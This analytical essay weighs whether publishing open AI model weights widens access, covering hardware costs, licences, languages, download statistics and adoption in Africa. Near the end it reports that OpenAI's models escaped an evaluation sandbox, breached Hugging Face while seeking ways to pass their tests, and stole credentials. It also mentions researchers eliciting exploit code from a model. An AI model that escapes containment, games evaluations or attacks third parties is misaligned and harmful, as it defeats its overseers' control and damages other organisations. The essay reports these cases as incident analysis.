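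AMD (2026) explains in its guide to running K3 that the chips have to keep all of the model's blocks in memory, rather than leaving most of the file on a disk. Each token uses only a few blocks, but different tokens use different ones. AMD calculates that K3, running on eight of the company's own chips and processing one text of a million tokens, takes up about 13% more memory than the size of the file, before some smaller overheads. An allowance of 20% is therefore reasonable for one long text, but handling many long texts at once takes more.

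NVIDIA does not publish prices for these chips. IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA H100 Price 2026* (2025), a consultancy's guide updated in October 2026, gives $31,000 to $32,000 for an H200, about the same as in early 2025. ThePricer found a working server with eight H200s for $318,117 in a November 2026 catalogue, 24% more than the chips alone would cost at $32,000 each. Two such servers, enough to run K3, would cost about $636,000.

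One server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B300 chips can also hold K3, though vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) warns that the model barely fits. IntuitionLabs prices such a server at $300,000 to $350,000 but mentions a reseller asking about $647,000. The cheapest way to run K3 on one's own hardware therefore costs between $300,000 and $650,000. Serving the public takes more than one server. According to the cloud company Northflank, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for that, which would mean eight B300 servers and at least $2.4 million.

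Prices also depend on the country. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports a Chinese offer of an H100 server for 3.4 million yuan, close to $500,000, while IntuitionLabs puts the price at $250,000 to $400,000. SMM cautions that one offer does not establish a market price.

The estimate for GLM-5.2 needs little correction, since vLLM's *GLM-5.2* recommends one server with eight H200s. It also describes a 4-bit version of about 465 GB. By the formula, that version would fit on four of NVIDIA's 180 GB B200 chips, although its instructions use eight.

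A hobbyist could afford to run Muse Glimmer. Meta's smaller 4-bit version needs about 17 GB of memory for text, or 19 GB if it also handles images, according to Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB, cost $1,599 when it came out in 2022. Changing the model is more expensive. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends one 80 GB H100 for light fine-tuning and eight for retraining all the weights.

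### Buying or renting a machine

The cloud company CoreWeave rents out a server with eight H200s for $50.44 an hour, according to ThePricer, or about $442,000 for a year of continuous use. Buying a similar server and keeping it in a commercial data centre costs about $424,000 for three years, not counting staff or extra networking. At these prices, buying is cheaper for someone who uses the server day and night for more than about nine months. Someone who needs it for eight hours each working day, and can rent it for only those hours, would have to use it for almost five years before buying became cheaper.

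Whether buying a chip is cheaper than renting one depends on the chip and the date. IntuitionLabs' *data center gpu pricing 2026* estimates that buying an H100 breaks even after 18 to 24 months of heavy use. H200 rents have risen much faster than H100 rents this year, which makes buying H200s more attractive to anyone who can afford them.

Organisations can try a large model on hardware rented by the hour, without buying their own. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, and the model was ready eleven minutes after the software started. A university department could afford an afternoon at that price. Hardware for small models is much cheaper to rent. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* lists RTX 4090s from 6 cents an hour.

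### Buying a machine or paying per token

Most people don't need a whole machine, even for an hour, and can pay a host by the token instead. In early 2025 DeepSeek charged $1.10 per million tokens generated by V3, so the $256,000 cost of eight H200s would have bought about 233 billion tokens, enough for one person to generate a million a day for 637 years.

| Model | H200s | Cost of the chips | Price per million tokens written | Tokens for the same money |
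|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, early 2025 | 8 | $256,000 | $1.10 | 233 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, late 2026 | 2 | $64,000 | $0.60 | 107 billion |
| Kimi K3, late 2026 | 16 | $512,000 | $15 | 34 billion |

The V4.1 Flash figures assume it is the same size as V4 Flash, and the K3 price is the one Northflank lists. K3's hardware costs twice as much as V3's, but its tokens cost almost 14 times as much, so its break-even point is much lower. For anyone with enough work to run on it, owning a machine for the best open models therefore makes more financial sense than it did in early 2025.

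This calculation leaves out the fee hosts charge for tokens the model reads, which strengthens the case for buying, and the owner's spending on electricity and space, which weakens it. A more realistic comparison uses whole jobs, such as reading 100,000 tokens and writing 10,000. At K3's prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, that job costs 45 cents. Two H200 servers cost about $849,000 over three years, including space and power, so the owner would have to run about 1,700 such jobs a day to break even.

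A bank or a large hospital might do that. But even a heavy user with fifty such jobs a day would pay a host only about $25,000 over the three years. Owners also need more jobs to break even whenever hosts lower their prices. At K3.1 Pro's 30 cents per job, the owner of the two servers would need about 2,600 jobs a day.

Even a gaming card is hard to justify on price alone. An RTX 4090 cost $1,599 at launch, which would buy 2.7 billion tokens from V4.1 Flash, enough to use a million a day for more than seven years. People who already own one pay only for electricity, and others may have good reasons besides price to run a model at home.

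### Why shared machines are cheap

To produce a token, the chips have to fetch the weights in use from memory and then calculate with them. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, at half a byte or more each, so the chips have to fetch at least 52 GB. By AMD's specifications, eight of its chips could do this in about 0.8 milliseconds at best. They could do the calculations, roughly 200 billion operations, in about 2.5 microseconds, less than a three-hundredth of the time. So when only one person is using the machine, its calculating units are idle nearly all the time.

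If fifty people use the machine at once, the chips can fetch a weight once and use it for everyone who needs it. The saving is smaller for models like K3, because different users' tokens need different blocks, so hosts need a very large number of simultaneous users to get the full benefit. This is one reason to serve such models from large groups of chips.

For an organisation that rents the CoreWeave server to run GLM-5.2, the cost per token depends on how heavily it uses the server. On eight H20 chips, which have as much memory as H200s, vLLM generated a little over 70 tokens a second for a single request. At that speed, one user generating text continuously would pay about $200 per million tokens. If she rented the server all day but used it only 5% of the time, she would pay $4,000 per million. Fifty people using it continuously, each at half that speed, would pay about $8 per million.

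The research firm SemiAnalysis measured the same effect in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*. Running V4 Pro on NVIDIA's GB300 systems costs $0.008 per million tokens when each user gets 103 tokens a second. At 234 tokens a second it costs $0.11, nearly 14 times as much, because fewer people can share the chips. These figures are for work done by agents, and they are costs to a large cloud company that owns its machines, not prices a customer would pay.

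Large owners also pay less for the same chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that an H200 costs them $1.22 an hour. The cloud company Nebius charges customers $5.40, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. A school that buys one server doesn't get the low cost, and it lacks the thousands of users needed to keep the server busy.

A university can get part of the benefit by sharing machines among its departments. SMM reports that one in northwestern China charges 1.2 yuan an hour for an RTX 4090, 38% less than a commercial platform. That rate may be subsidized, so sharing may not account for the whole difference.

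### Whether falling prices will solve the problem

Supporters of publication can reply that all these costs are temporary, because hosts compete on price and the cost of a given level of ability has been falling fast. Gomes cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, and about 40-fold a year for middling scores. He also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

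These reductions are large enough to warrant caution about saying that AI is too expensive for the poor. A task that today's cheap models do well will probably cost very little in a few years. But the estimates hold ability constant, while people often want the best model available. The best open models have become more expensive to use, from $1.10 per million tokens for DeepSeek V3 to $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The price of helping a clinic with leaflets is falling fast, but the clinic may not benefit as much if it has to compete with a company that uses the best model.

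Gomes accepts the figures but doubts that lower prices solve the problem for poorer countries. The objection is more about control than access. Prices have fallen most for running models that others have trained, and a country that uses cheap foreign hosts still depends on them.

Small models have improved as well. Muse Glimmer scores 83.5% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, according to Hugging Face. DeepSeek reported 59.1% for V3 in December 2024. In under two years, the hardware needed for such a score went from a $256,000 set of chips to a single gaming card, or one H100 if the model's weights are not rounded. The comparison somewhat favors Muse Glimmer, because it reasons at length before answering and V3 did not.

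Large models have also improved. Moonshot's model card *Kimi K3* reports a score of 93.5% for K3 on the same test, ten points above Muse Glimmer. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests long tasks at a computer's command line, Muse Glimmer scores 51.7 and K3 scores 88.3. The gap is much wider for the long, independent work that people increasingly give to agents. Someone with a gaming card can now run a model at home that gives very good advice, but a company can run a more capable one.

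### The memory shortage

Hardware prices have been rising in 2026. AI data centres have bought so much memory that AI orders and long-term contracts now take up about half of manufacturers' capacity, according to a forecast by the market research firm IDC, reported in Mediasat's *IDC* (2026). The chips that run large models have also become more expensive to rent. Between January and September, rents rose 160% for H200s and 35% for H100s, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Nebius raised its prices by 17% to 21% in October.

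Token prices have not risen with chip rents so far, at least at Moonshot, which charges a third less for K3.1 Pro than for K3. Hosts that rent their chips can offset higher rents for a while with better software and busier machines, but not indefinitely, so past price drops are not a reliable guide to prices in 2027.

The shortage more directly harms people who want to run a model at home. IDC expects the average price of a PC to rise another 15.7% in 2027 and PC sales to fall to their lowest level since 2005. It expects the average smartphone to cost $682 in 2027, about 50% more than in 2025. Part of that increase comes from cheap phones disappearing, which raises the average even if other phones cost the same. IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028.

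The cheapest devices are affected most. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027. Phones under $100 may disappear. IDC (2026) wrote in August that manufacturers shipped 173 million of them in 2025, but that shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were almost 60% lower than a year earlier. IDC also expects total phone shipments in 2027 to fall by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa but only 3% in the United States, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

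These are forecasts, and another firm, Counterpoint, expects the worldwide fall in 2027 to be about half as large as IDC does. People can also keep their old phones or buy used ones. An old phone can use a hosted model, which needs only a browser and a connection, but it usually has too little memory to run a good model itself. New phones may not help much either. Bez Kabli reports that manufacturers have been putting less memory into some of them to keep prices down. The shortage therefore makes people more dependent on hosts, and it shuts out some of those who would have bought their first phone.

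### Whom publication reaches

To run the largest models on its own hardware, an organisation needs at least $300,000 for a machine and enough work to justify buying it. Cloud companies, governments, big businesses and some universities can do this, and smaller organisations can rent the hardware for a few hours at a time. Many more people can run small models. A gaming computer with 24 GB of graphics memory is enough, and an ordinary PC can run heavily compressed models such as the 5.9 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B.

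Everyone else who benefits uses the model through a company that hosts it. A clinic that ran 500 jobs a month on V4.1 Flash, each with 100,000 tokens read and 10,000 written, would pay about $10.50 a month. That is a real gain in access, although closed models are also available through free accounts and subscriptions. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that software developers pay several times less for subscriptions to closed models than they would for the same models by the token. A heavy user may therefore pay more for an open model than for a subscription to a closed one, even if the open model is cheaper per token.

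Publishing a model's weights does not give access to people who have no usable device or connection, or who have no way to pay a host and no free service to use. Some much better-off organisations also go without. A small hospital that must keep its patient records in the building, and needs a model as good as Kimi K3, cannot use a host, and it cannot afford the machine to run K3 itself. It can download K3 but will have to settle for using something like Muse Glimmer.

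## Testing the access claim: who can use a published model, and who does

If a donor gave the rural clinic a computer that could run Muse Glimmer, cost would no longer be the obstacle, but the clinic might still lack steady electricity or someone to install the model. The model might also not support the languages the clinic needs, or its licence might not allow the clinic's intended use.

### Skills and staff

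Installing a model can be difficult without technical knowledge. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, publishes a family of models called Sunflower for Uganda's languages. One of them has 9 billion weights, which at full precision do not fit on a chip with 16 GB of memory. People can use such a chip for free on Google's Colab website, but it is an old design that cannot use the common 8-bit format. According to Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B-bnb-4bit*, the model can run there only at 4 bits. A nurse could hardly be expected to know this, so Sunbird AI made a 4-bit version and posted it for everyone.

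Many volunteers do the same kind of work. Hugging Face (2026) reports that models from independent developers rose from 17% of downloads on its site before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that many of these developers compress, adapt and repost companies' models. One person's expertise can therefore save thousands of others from doing this work themselves, but those users still need enough skill to find the right version and notice when it gives bad answers.

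A rough comparison suggests that few people handle weights themselves. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that one person in six was using generative AI by the end of that year, which is around a billion people. That is little more than one Hugging Face account per hundred AI users. Some people download models without an account, and one engineer with an account may run a model for a whole company, so published weights reach more people than this ratio suggests.

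### Electricity and connections

A downloaded model works without the internet, which helps where the connection often fails. The 5.9 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B fits on a memory stick, so a district office with a good connection could pass it on to a hundred clinics without one. But running a model locally takes much more power than using a hosted one from a phone. An RTX 4090 can draw 450 watts, far more than a small household solar kit supplies. The World Bank and its partner agencies estimated that 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, about 85% of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

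Using a hosted model takes less power than running one locally but requires a better internet connection. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 94% of people in high-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 23% in low-income countries. The hosts' computers are also far from many users. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. People in other countries who use a cloud host have to send their prompts abroad, even if the model is open.

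### Languages

A model that is excellent in English may be useless in Luganda, which millions of Ugandans speak. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) compared models on general-knowledge questions in three African languages. Each question has four answer options, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Score, % | Luganda | Kinyarwanda | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 25.2 | 26.0 | 33.4 |
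| Sunflower-32B (open, adapted from Qwen3-32B) | 37.0 | 38.6 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 52.8 | 64.2 | 77.4 |

In Luganda, the original Qwen model did no better than chance. These models are old now, and the GPT-4o scores come from an earlier study, so the exact gaps matter less than the pattern. All three models did best in Swahili, which has the most speakers. Akera and colleagues explain that developers prioritize widely spoken languages for understandable commercial reasons. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) finds that, among Hugging Face models that state any language, over 75% list English.

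Speakers of smaller languages also need more tokens to say the same thing. Developers choose a model's vocabulary to suit the text they train on, so common English words are often one token each, while a word in a language that is rare in that text may take many. Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. At that extreme, a job that costs 30 cents in one language with Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost $4.50 in the other. Someone running the model at home would pay nothing per token, but would wait 15 times as long for the answer.

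Open weights help with this problem because people who have them can change the vocabulary and retrain the model to use it. AI Singapore did so for SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages. SeaLLM, which Alibaba's researchers built on Meta's Llama 2, can represent text in non-Latin scripts up to nine times as compactly as models designed for English, according to Akera and colleagues. Customers of a closed model must wait for its developer to make such a change.

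### Licence terms

Licences for open-weight models mostly restrict companies that want to sell access to a model, and rarely affect people who run one for themselves. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, for example, lets anyone use and modify the model internally but requires larger hosting businesses to negotiate. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes similar terms for Alibaba's largest open-weight model. GLM-5.2 has a permissive licence, and SemiAnalysis notes the promise of "no regional limits" in its model card.

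| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Moonshot's own | Alibaba's own | MIT |
| Hosting businesses need a separate agreement | Above $20 million in revenue over 12 months | Above $50 million a year | Never |
| Makers of coding assistants need one | Not as such | Above $50 million a year | Never |
| Products must display the model's name | Above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | The same | Never |

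Moonshot counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, including income unrelated to AI. A Kenyan phone company wanting to sell K3 to local start-ups would therefore need Moonshot's agreement before its first sale. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

A model's licence can affect the price the clinic pays a host. When Moonshot published K3, Willison (2026) found seven providers offering it on OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. DeepSeek's models have an MIT licence, and other hosts have sometimes charged less than DeepSeek. This difference is consistent with Moonshot's licence discouraging competition, but it is weak evidence, because K3 is also expensive to run and launch prices may not last.

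A smaller model does not always have a looser licence. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. But Qwen's terms for another small model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, require every business that offers hosting or an AI work assistant to get a separate licence, whatever its revenue. Two programmers in Kampala could build and sell a coding assistant with Qwen3.8-27B without asking permission, but they would need a separate licence to do so with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

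Published weights may also lack features of the hosted version. According to Qwen's model card, the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max handles only text, while Alibaba's hosted version can also read images. A clinic that wants a model to transcribe photos of paper forms would need the hosted version or a different model.

These terms may not be binding. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* points out that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights, and that licences that rely on copyright fail if it doesn't. This uncertainty is likely to deter a hospital with a cautious lawyer more than a company that never reads the licence.

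### Rules on age and country

Developers of closed models decide whom to serve. Anthropic, for instance, has required users of its chatbot to be at least 18, while OpenAI has accepted teenagers from 13. Nobody checks the age of a person running a downloaded model, so a 15-year-old can use one, but without the protection an age limit provides.

Country rules exclude far more people. Many American AI services are unavailable in Russia, Iran and Cuba because of sanctions, company policy or the local government. A chatbot that accepts users in such places can gain a large market share. Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 43% in Russia and about 25% in Iran (ClickOrlando, 2026). AI use was low in Belarus and Cuba, so even a large share there meant few users.

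Licences for open-weight models can also restrict use by country. Meta's licences for the versions of Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 that can read images gave no rights to people or companies based in the European Union, although they could still use products that others had built with these models. A hospital in Paris could therefore have found a copy but could not lawfully have installed it.

### What download counts measure

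Supporters of open models often cite downloads as evidence of access. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that its Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months. Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks prominent language models on Hugging Face, put Qwen's total up to March at nearly a billion. These counts cover different models and months, so they are hard to compare.

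Download totals do not count people. Three billion downloads would be more than one for every three people on Earth, but automated systems account for some of the total, since a program may fetch the same file each time it starts or runs a test. A company whose tests fetch a model 200 times a day would add 73,000 downloads in a year, while a host that fetches the model once and serves a million people would add one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reduces repeat counting by using Hugging Face's internal records with duplicates removed, but download records cannot show how many people a host serves.

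Most downloads aren't of chatbots like Kimi either. According to Hugging Face, the median downloaded model had only 406 million weights in 2025, up from 326 million two years earlier. Programmers use models of that size for search, tagging and sorting documents, often inside other software. The mean size rose much faster, from 827 million weights to 20.8 billion, because a minority of users downloaded very large models.

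Use is also very concentrated, so publishing a model does not guarantee that anyone will use it. theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of the models and other repositories on Hugging Face receive 99.2% of the downloads, and that 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times.

Download figures by country usually refer to the country that made the model. Chinese models received 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to March 2026, but this doesn't show how many were in China, Kenya or Brazil. Hugging Face says that people tend to use models most in the regions that developed them, which suggests that countries with their own AI industry benefit most. It also reports that over 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on the site, but gives no such figure for clinics or schools.

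Counts of modified models are better evidence that people are building something. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) cites Hugging Face's count of more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen and 83,000 from Google's models. But Hugging Face's counts for Qwen in March ranged from 113,000 to over 200,000, depending on which labels it included, and Alibaba claims more than 300,000. *The ATOM Report* uses a stricter method, leaving out models with five or fewer downloads and those that only repackage the original to run on a home computer.

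### Traffic and surveys of use

Hosting companies can measure how much people use a model after its release. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5% of businesses' tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026. But tokens are a poor guide to the number of users, because a few programmers with busy agents can use more tokens than many clinics. A clinic's 500 jobs a month might use 55 million tokens, while a single attempt at AISI's simulated network attack could use 100 million.

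Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used any generative AI product, and by that measure the world is far from equal access. At the end of 2025, the share was 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South. By the second quarter of 2026, the North had reached 28.8% and the gap was still widening, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

Differences between individual countries are much larger. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts use at 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates and 48.6% in Norway. For the same quarter, iAfrica reports 10.1% in Nigeria, 8.7% in Kenya and less than 8% in Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia. Making the best models does not guarantee wide use, since the United States ranked 24th at the end of 2025, with 28.3%.

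The gap grew while companies were publishing many strong models. This counts against the claim that publication alone makes access equal. It does not show that publication widened the gap, which might have grown even faster if the models had not been published.

These are estimates from data that Microsoft's products send back, adjusted for each country's devices and internet use. In countries where most people go online with a phone that runs no Microsoft software, the estimates depend heavily on the adjustments. Someone who asked a chatbot one question also counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

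| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Copies fetched from a site | How many people use each copy, and how many downloads are automatic |
| Derived models | Modified versions that people post | Private versions, and whether anyone uses the posted ones |
| Hosting traffic | Tokens that pass through one service | The number of users, and everyone who uses another service |
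| Microsoft's estimate | People who used any generative AI | Whether the model was open, how much they used it and what for |

### DeepSeek in Africa

DeepSeek's success in Africa is often cited as an example of how open models can help poorer countries. Capacity reports that Microsoft estimates DeepSeek use is two to four times as high there as in other regions, and ClickOrlando puts its market share at 11% to 14% in countries including Ethiopia, Uganda, Zimbabwe and Niger. Microsoft says the permissive licence and the free chatbot together removed financial and technical barriers.

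For most users, though, the chatbot probably mattered much more than the licence. DeepSeek's app is a hosted service, like ChatGPT. DeepSeek was often the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei, and Huawei helped promote it in Africa. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private and offered the same free app on the same phones, those users would have had the same access.

The licence may still have helped indirectly. It let other companies host the model and local developers build products with it, and the attention after the release probably brought people to the app. Microsoft's figures do not measure these effects separately.

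These market shares also represent a small part of the population. If 8% of working-age Ugandans use AI and DeepSeek has 14% of that market, both at the top of the reported ranges, then about 1.1% of working-age Ugandans use DeepSeek.

### When access brings unequal benefits

People with the same access may not benefit equally. In Sierra Leone, Google DeepMind ran a randomised trial of a hosted tutor that uses its closed Gemini model (*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...*, 2026). Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations after eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with the tutor, and stronger pupils gained most. The overall rise was more than pupils there usually gain in a year, and would take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

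The trial shows that a company can widen access in a poor country without publishing a model's weights, if schools have the equipment and teachers to use the service. It also shows that an effective tool can increase inequality among the people who receive it. Every pupil had the tutor, so a developer judging a release by equal access would count the classroom as a success, but one who cared about equal results would want to know how to help the weaker pupils benefit as much.

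An earlier trial in Kenya had a more worrying result. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) followed 640 small-business owners for five months. Some, chosen at random, got a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no significant difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with it, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

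If a strong business earned $100 a week and a weak one $50, these effects would raise the first to $115 and lower the second to $46. The strong business would then earn two and a half times as much as the weak one, up from twice as much. Both groups asked for advice, but the struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems. GPT-4 is now very old, and better models may have reduced this problem. Neither trial compared an open model with a closed one, and there is no obvious reason the same advice would be more useful coming from published weights.

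### Taking part in development

So far, hosted services seem to meet most of ordinary users' needs. The strongest reply is that people should be able to help make AI as well as use it. Gomes and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, both support a version of this view. For a community that cannot train its own model, adapting someone else's open weights may be the only way to take part in development. Gomes adds that cheap access to a foreign model does not give a country the ability to adapt one to its own languages, institutions and laws.

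Sunflower is a good test of this argument. Akera and colleagues, a team of 14, wanted a model that understood nearly all of Uganda's 40 or so languages. They started with Qwen 3, which had already learned grammar, facts and reasoning from far more text than they could have collected. Then they needed a lot besides the weights:

- **Text and speech.** Much of the material was not online. They scanned out-of-print books and dictionaries, and transcribed over 500 hours of talk shows from a local radio station, using a speech model that they had first trained on ten Ugandan languages.
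- **People who spoke the languages.** Professional translators produced a test in 31 languages with help from Makerere University, and volunteers looked for mistakes.
- **Engineers.** Early versions got stuck in endless loops and invented facts, so the team had to retrain them with examples of good and bad answers.
- **Money and chips.** The Hewlett Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre paid for the work. The main training run for the larger model took eight hours on eight H200s.

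Renting those chips for eight hours would cost about $400 at CoreWeave's current price. Failed attempts and later training would add to this, but the local knowledge was clearly much harder to get than the computing. The team could never have afforded the original training, but because the weights were published, it only had to do the work that people in Uganda were best placed to do.

Sunflower came first in 24 of the 31 languages, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the leading closed models of the time. The larger Sunflower model averaged 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely a translation matches a professional's, up from 0.19 for the original Qwen. When asked in Acholi how to apply for a passport, the smaller Sunflower model explained what to do, while ChatGPT responded as if the question were about distances. The team designed its own test around uses such as medical conversations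 and farming advice, so the results are good evidence about those uses but weaker evidence about others.

Sunflower remained far behind GPT-4o on the general-knowledge questions, averaging 41.7% against 64.8%. It also handled slang poorly, and it sometimes replied in Acholi to questions in Dopadhola, a language for which it had little training text. A Ugandan clinic might sensibly use Sunflower to translate a leaflet and a closed model to check its medical information.

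Adapting a model also means accepting many of the original developer's decisions. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that when developers share neither data nor code, their choices become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. The compressed Sunflower, for example, inherited a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, and the parts of the model that handle it take up about 4.1 of its 7.9 GB. A team starting from scratch for Ugandan languages could have chosen a much smaller vocabulary.

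Open weights may not be the only way to take part. Closed developers could work with the same translators and radio stations, and some sell fine-tuning to their customers. But the developers would choose which languages to include, and Akera and colleagues doubt that central developers will cover most of the world's languages soon. Fine-tuning services also usually accept sample conversations, whereas Sunbird retrained its model on about 750 million characters of text.

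Munga reports that Sunbird also used more than one supplier, choosing Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, for newer work. The small Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run and can work on a phone. Developers can also train them on speech, which makes them useful to people who cannot read.

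## What downloadable weights secure that a hosted service does not

Sunbird could move from Qwen to Gemma without asking Alibaba, and Alibaba could not have taken back the copy of Qwen that Sunbird already had. A count of users or hours does not measure this kind of security.

Suppose a clinic in Kampala and a clinic in Boston pay the same price for the same closed model and use it equally. Their access is equal by any measure of use, but the American government can order the company to stop serving foreigners, and it made a decision of this kind in June 2026. The Ugandan clinic has no vote in that government and little hope of suing it. The best argument that publication matters for fairness, even if it doesn't equalise use, is that nobody can take a published model back from the people most exposed to such decisions.

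### Three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with the less restricted Mythos 5 for approved organisations working on cyberdefence. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

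The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the order's most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter saying that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about chips for particular Chinese customers, but a ban covering all foreigners was unprecedented.

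The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the fault. But if it was right, the order took a model away from hundreds of millions of people because of an ability they could easily find elsewhere.

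Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5, at first only to some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, when Anthropic was still talking to it about extending Mythos 5 to Anthropic's other approved partners, some of them abroad. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

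Fable 5 also came back with a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless coding requests and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic announced this change and notifies users whenever a request is blocked. Another provider might not disclose such a change, and its customers would find it hard to prove. Downloaded weights stay the same until their owner alters them.

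A downloaded copy of Fable 5 would have kept working throughout, but Anthropic would have been very unlikely to publish a model with such hacking abilities, and being able to recall a model is useful when the danger is real. Most users could also manage with another model for three weeks. The case better illustrates the limits of having several suppliers. Customers could get Fable 5 from Anthropic or any of three big cloud companies, but all four stopped offering it because they depended on Anthropic's permission. Independent hosts of an open model don't need its developer's permission to keep running it, unless the licence requires it.

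### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July showed that hosted models can fail a customer in an emergency even when nobody has withdrawn them. A malicious dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers. The intruder then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion.

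Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff used AI to help reconstruct an intruder's actions from a log of more than 17,000 entries. They first tried leading models through commercial interfaces, but the work required submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the analysis did not send any of the stolen credentials referenced in the log outside the company.

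Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intrusion had happened during an evaluation of its own models. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models had escaped their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) explains that they were looking for ways to pass OpenAI's tests.

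Some later accounts exaggerate what GLM-5.2 did. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face used it to detect the attack, and an article for the World Economic Forum credits it with deterring the attack. Hugging Face mentions using it only for the analysis afterwards. Although its business depends on people sharing weights, the company also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

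A reader commenting on the disclosure asked what smaller companies without Hugging Face's chips should do, and whether a model with 27 billion weights would be good enough. Another replied that four "Sparks", NVIDIA's small desktop machines, could run GLM-5.2. That is plausible for the 465 GB version, since four machines have 512 GB of memory in total, but they cost several thousand dollars each and someone has to set them up in advance. A company without them could use a host with looser filters, but it would have to send its stolen credentials to strangers. Both companies would have the same right to use GLM-5.2, but only the one with the machines could use it privately.

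### Privacy, choice of host and research

Customers of a hosted service must accept its rules on data. Anthropic, for instance, required 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, but organisations whose records must stay on their own networks cannot use the model.

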